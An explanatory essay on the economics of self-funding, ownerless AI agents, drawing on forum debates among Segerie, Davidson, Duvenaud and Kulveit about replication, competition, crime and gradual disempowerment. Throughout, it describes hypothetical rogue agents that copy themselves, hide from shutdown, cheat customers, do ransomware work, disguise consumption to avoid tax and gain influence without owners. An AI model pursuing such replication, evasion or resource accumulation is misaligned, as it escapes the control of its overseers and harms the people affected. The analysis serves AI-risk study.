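An agent that breaks even on average will still have good and bad days. Suppose it has $50 saved, and each day it is equally likely to gain or lose $5. It will take 100 days on average to reach either $100 or zero, and the two are equally likely. If it continues indefinitely, it is certain to run out of money. An owned agent in the same position can survive a bad month if its owner tops up the account.

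Even a small average surplus makes a large difference. If each day has a probability p above one half of being a good one, and the agent starts with enough money for k bad days in a row, then:

chance of ever running out = ((1 − p)/p)^k

With p at 55%, the agent makes an average of 50 cents a day. Its chance of ever running out of money is 13% if it starts with $50 and 0.2% if it starts with $150. Qu and colleagues therefore expect a self-funding agent to hold reserves against variable income and failures, though an agent that earns no surplus can build them only by luck.

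Copying can keep a population going even when individual agents fail. Suppose every agent that reaches $100 starts a copy and gives it half the money. About half the agents then go broke and the others each become two, so their number stays about the same on average. A large population could last a long time this way, though any one agent's line would eventually die out. The population can grow only if its members earn a surplus.

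### Companies would get there first

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) considers an agent that can reliably earn the $1 an hour it costs to rent a processor. If it could earn more, it could pay for additional copies of itself, and their number could grow exponentially. Segerie expects the number to level off eventually but worries that the remaining agents would be hard to get rid of.

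One of Segerie's readers argued that people would use this ability for profit before any agent used it on its own. An agent that can pay for itself can presumably earn a little more, and a company would want that profit. The company would keep renting more servers, let the agent help set up new copies, and retain the power to shut down any that misbehaved. Companies like this would drive the price of AI services down, or the cost of compute up, until the two were equal, leaving no surplus for a rogue agent that arrived later.

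Qu and colleagues describe an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. They also report that one inexpensive model cost about $1 an hour to run. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would spend $168 on a week of continuous operation and keep $32. Anybody who heard about this could start a hundred agents and hope to make $3,200 a week. The extra posts could soon reduce what each post earned, even if no rogue agents took part.

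The reader's argument is convincing for ordinary work, which companies can do with similar models at the same cost or less. But a rogue agent with ordinary costs could still pay for its compute if prices fell to cost, and so keep operating. It would struggle to do so if it also faced a penalty for operating outside the law. Because companies need time to expand, a rogue agent that appeared soon after a large improvement in AI could earn a surplus until they caught up. One that ran on an unreleased model could sell work that no company yet offered.

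Such a lead might not last. Another reader pointed out that a rogue agent would have to hide from people trying to shut it down while keeping up with leading developers that had far more compute. If lawful agents' costs fell by 30% in a year and the rogue agent's stayed at 70 cents, it would lose its advantage over most of them. It might keep up by downloading new open-weight models, but lawful sellers could download them too.

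### Self-funding agents that undercut one another

In a story from another forum post, the creator of a freelance coding agent gives it $50 and then leaves it alone. The agent wins a $40 job, spends $30 on compute and keeps $10. Its instructions are to start a copy with a $50 balance whenever its own balance passes $150.

At a profit of $10 a job, the agent needs 11 jobs before it can start a copy. One of its descendants finds that it can win more work by bidding less, and its copies do the same. If their bids push the price down to $31 a job, a new agent needs 101 jobs to start a copy. At $30, it earns nothing toward one. In the story, thousands of descendants saturate the freelance sites within six months, margins almost vanish, and some lineages die out. Others survive by selling their own software or by cheating customers and other agents.

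The story is meant as an illustration rather than a forecast, but its economics are sound. The agents' surplus funds the competitors that later eliminate it. This would happen even if the agents had no human owners, although it would probably happen sooner with companies that have a hundred servers.

A website called Spore.fun has tried something similar since 2024. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, its agents have their own wallets and social-media accounts and issue digital tokens to fund themselves. They also create successors. A study of the site found that some agents survived, others died out, and some exploited the way the platform worked. The agents raised money by issuing tokens, not by completing tasks for customers, so their survival is only weak evidence that an agent could support itself through paid work.

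If agents copy themselves with their own money, the agents that spend the most on copying will tend to become the most common. An agent that saves its 5-cent surplus may be richer than one that spends it on copies, but it will have fewer descendants. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Szentes, 2024) models a related danger in an economy where AI systems produce hardware that runs further AI systems. In this model, even a well-behaved AI causes trouble unless the AI in the hardware it produces is also well behaved. The version that spreads fastest comes to dominate, and it can divert more and more resources from what people want.

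### Why crime is only a partial exception

Lawful agents don't compete for illegal work, so they don't push down its price. People also charge more for it because they risk prison and many refuse to do it. An agent that was willing to do the work and couldn't be imprisoned could at first charge what human criminals charge, while paying only for compute and other expenses.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives a rough idea of that income. In one of its models, a ten-person ransomware gang collects $2.1 million a year, and each member makes about $150,000 after costs. That is five times the salary the model assumes for a Russian cybersecurity professional, but ordinary for one in Western Europe or the US. If an agent could take one member's place at a cost of $20,000 a year, it would keep about $130,000.

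Other criminals can run agents too. Their victims don't choose the lowest bidder, so the competition works more like bitcoin mining, with more offenders sharing the available money. The study cites an estimate that ransom payments worldwide came to $813 million in 2024. At the gang's $210,000 of revenue per member, that would support about 3,900 people. If agents could do the same work for $20,000 each and total payments stayed the same, adding agents would be profitable until there were about 40,000, at which point each would only cover its costs.

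Total payments would probably change. More attacks could bring in more money at first, but victims would spend more on defence and might refuse to pay. Some kinds of crime, particularly those that are hard to copy, could stay profitable for a while. The 40,000 agents would still do a great deal of harm, even though none earned a surplus.

Being ownerless is more useful in crime than in lawful work. A person who runs criminal agents wants compensation for the risk of prison, while an ownerless agent has nobody to compensate. If the person wants $50,000 a year and runs ten agents, that adds $5,000 to the yearly cost of each. With a thousand agents, it adds only $50, so a large criminal business could compete with rogue agents on almost equal terms. Rogue agents also have to spend money on hiding from the authorities, which puts them at a disadvantage in lawful markets but less so in crime,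 where their rivals have to hide too.

### Would subsistence pay leave people in control?

If competition leaves AI agents with no surplus, they can't save, and people might keep most of the world's wealth even after AI takes over their jobs. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) uses this argument against a paper predicting that people will slowly lose economic, cultural and political influence as AI replaces them.

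Davidson considers three possibilities. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, more compute and competition may push those wages down to subsistence, leaving people's income from capital much larger. If wages stay high, governments can tax more than half of them and give the money to people. Davidson adds that only a small fraction of people may own enough capital to benefit, which could lead to extreme inequality among humans.

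One commenter objected that the point about subsistence seemed "to prove too much", because it would also imply that monkeys have nothing to fear from humans, who would keep reproducing until they too lived at subsistence. But humans with no savings could still take over the monkeys' forest.

Davidson answered that low wages matter because AI systems would spend everything they earned on renting compute, leaving them little influence over what the economy produced for its customers. Davidson also thought the comparison with monkeys failed because no part of the human economy exists to supply monkeys with goods, whereas an economy full of AI would still produce things for the people who owned its wealth. Enormous resources might go into processors, but only as far as that helped to provide for people.

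This answer works if people own the machines. An ownerless agent that rents a server needs income from customers to cover the rent, and the server's owner can spend that rent on things people want. If agents owned the processors, power stations and chip factories themselves, they could keep one another running without selling anything to people, who would then be much closer to the position of the monkeys.

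David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of the paper Davidson was criticising, replied that the argument also seemed to imply that companies could never grow, because competition should push their revenue down to their expenses. Yet some companies earn more than their expenses, invest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size or their network of users, and some AI systems could do the same.

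Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit, just as human wages usually hadn't, but thought they might come close. The exchange ended in some confusion, apparently because a stray "not" reversed the meaning of Davidson's reply. Duvenaud answered that they must have got mixed up, since he had also been arguing that people would not keep more money than AI.

There is disagreement about how often an agent's surplus would last long enough to become capital. Duvenaud's comparison with companies shows that competition does not always prevent growth. But a company's profits belong to its shareholders, and an owned agent's surplus belongs to its owner. An AI system can become rich in its own right only if it can keep the money it earns.

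Davidson doubted that competition would give AI systems the right to own property. A person can compete by telling an AI to make as much money as possible, without supervising it, and still own what it earns. An ownerless agent likewise gains no cost advantage from renting its own server. People might give AI systems property out of sympathy, or fail to stop rogue ones from taking it, but they would not have to do either to keep prices low.

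### Whether people can hold on to their wealth

People who start out with all the wealth may not keep it. In an interview about the paper, Duvenaud gave the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of them missed out on the huge new source of wealth that followed.

On the forum, Davidson expected people to avoid this by having AI invest for them. Duvenaud pointed out that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, even with good advice. A commenter replied that such rules would restrict AI investors at least as much. Duvenaud agreed that most AI systems would be excluded, but thought those inside a successful company could copy themselves quickly and build on their advantage. The commenter answered that people with the same access and AI help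 should be able to grow just as fast, so the likely winners would be well-connected people rather than AI systems.

How much each side reinvests also matters. Suppose agents own 1% of all wealth and reinvest all their returns, while people spend some of theirs, so human wealth grows three percentage points a year more slowly. Even if the agents earned no surplus from work, they would own half of all wealth after about 150 years. If the gap were 30 points, as it could be in an economy growing as fast as Hanson expected, they would reach half in about 15 years.

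Davidson suggested giving everyone money from taxes on AI, requiring them to invest it, and letting them withdraw only the interest. This would give people a lasting income. But if they withdrew all the interest, their wealth would stay the same while any agent that reinvested its returns would grow richer. To keep their share of total wealth, people would have to spend less than the interest or tax the agents' wealth.

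Taxes on AI agents' profits may be hard to collect. A commenter argued that an AI system would have many ways to blur the line between its own consumption and its business expenses. For example, an agent might report no profit because it spent its earnings on processors it claimed to need for work, then use them for its own projects. Davidson agreed that AI systems could avoid tax this way while shifting the economy towards what they wanted. Competition would limit this spending in routine work, because an agent that needed 95 cents for a task but charged a dollar to spend 5 cents on itself would lose customers to one that charged 95 cents.

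Jan Kulveit, another co-author, stressed that property and taxation depend on a state willing to enforce them. Duvenaud added that theft does more damage to people who cannot earn wages. A worker who loses their savings can start again, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. In his interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he worried that people who depended on state payments might have to campaign constantly to keep them, against others who argued that the same resources could support millions of more sympathetic virtual beings.

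### Pay, resources and wealth are different things

The commenters sometimes argue past each other because low pay for each agent is compatible with a huge total. Suppose every agent is ownerless and needs $5,000 of compute a year:

| Agents | Pay per agent | Total spent on compute | Total left to spend freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $5,000 | $5 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion | $5,000 | $50 trillion | $0 |
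| 1 billion | $5,100 | $5 trillion | $100 billion |
| 1 billion | $10,000 | $5 trillion | $5 trillion |

Going from one billion agents to ten billion multiplies their total resource use by ten but leaves each agent's pay and savings unchanged. The commenter who mentioned monkeys was concerned with total resource use. Agents with no savings could still use most of the world's electricity if somebody paid for their work or they had their own power supply.

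Davidson was concerned with the money agents have left after paying for compute. At subsistence they have none, however many of them there are, so they can't buy land, fund political campaigns or outbid people for anything except compute. But the amount left over is sensitive to small changes in pay. With a surplus of only 2%, a billion agents would save $100 billion a year. If they invested it at 5%, they would have about $3.3 trillion after 20 years. This would still be a small share of the world's wealth, but it could buy a great deal of influence if a single agent controlled it.

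Agents may also have influence without wealth. Kulveit pointed to anonymous social-media accounts, some run by people with very little money, whose posts affect American political debate and reach billionaires such as Elon Musk. Davidson replied that people would own and control the AI systems that produced such material. His reply would not apply to a rogue agent, which could keep posting as long as it covered its running cost.
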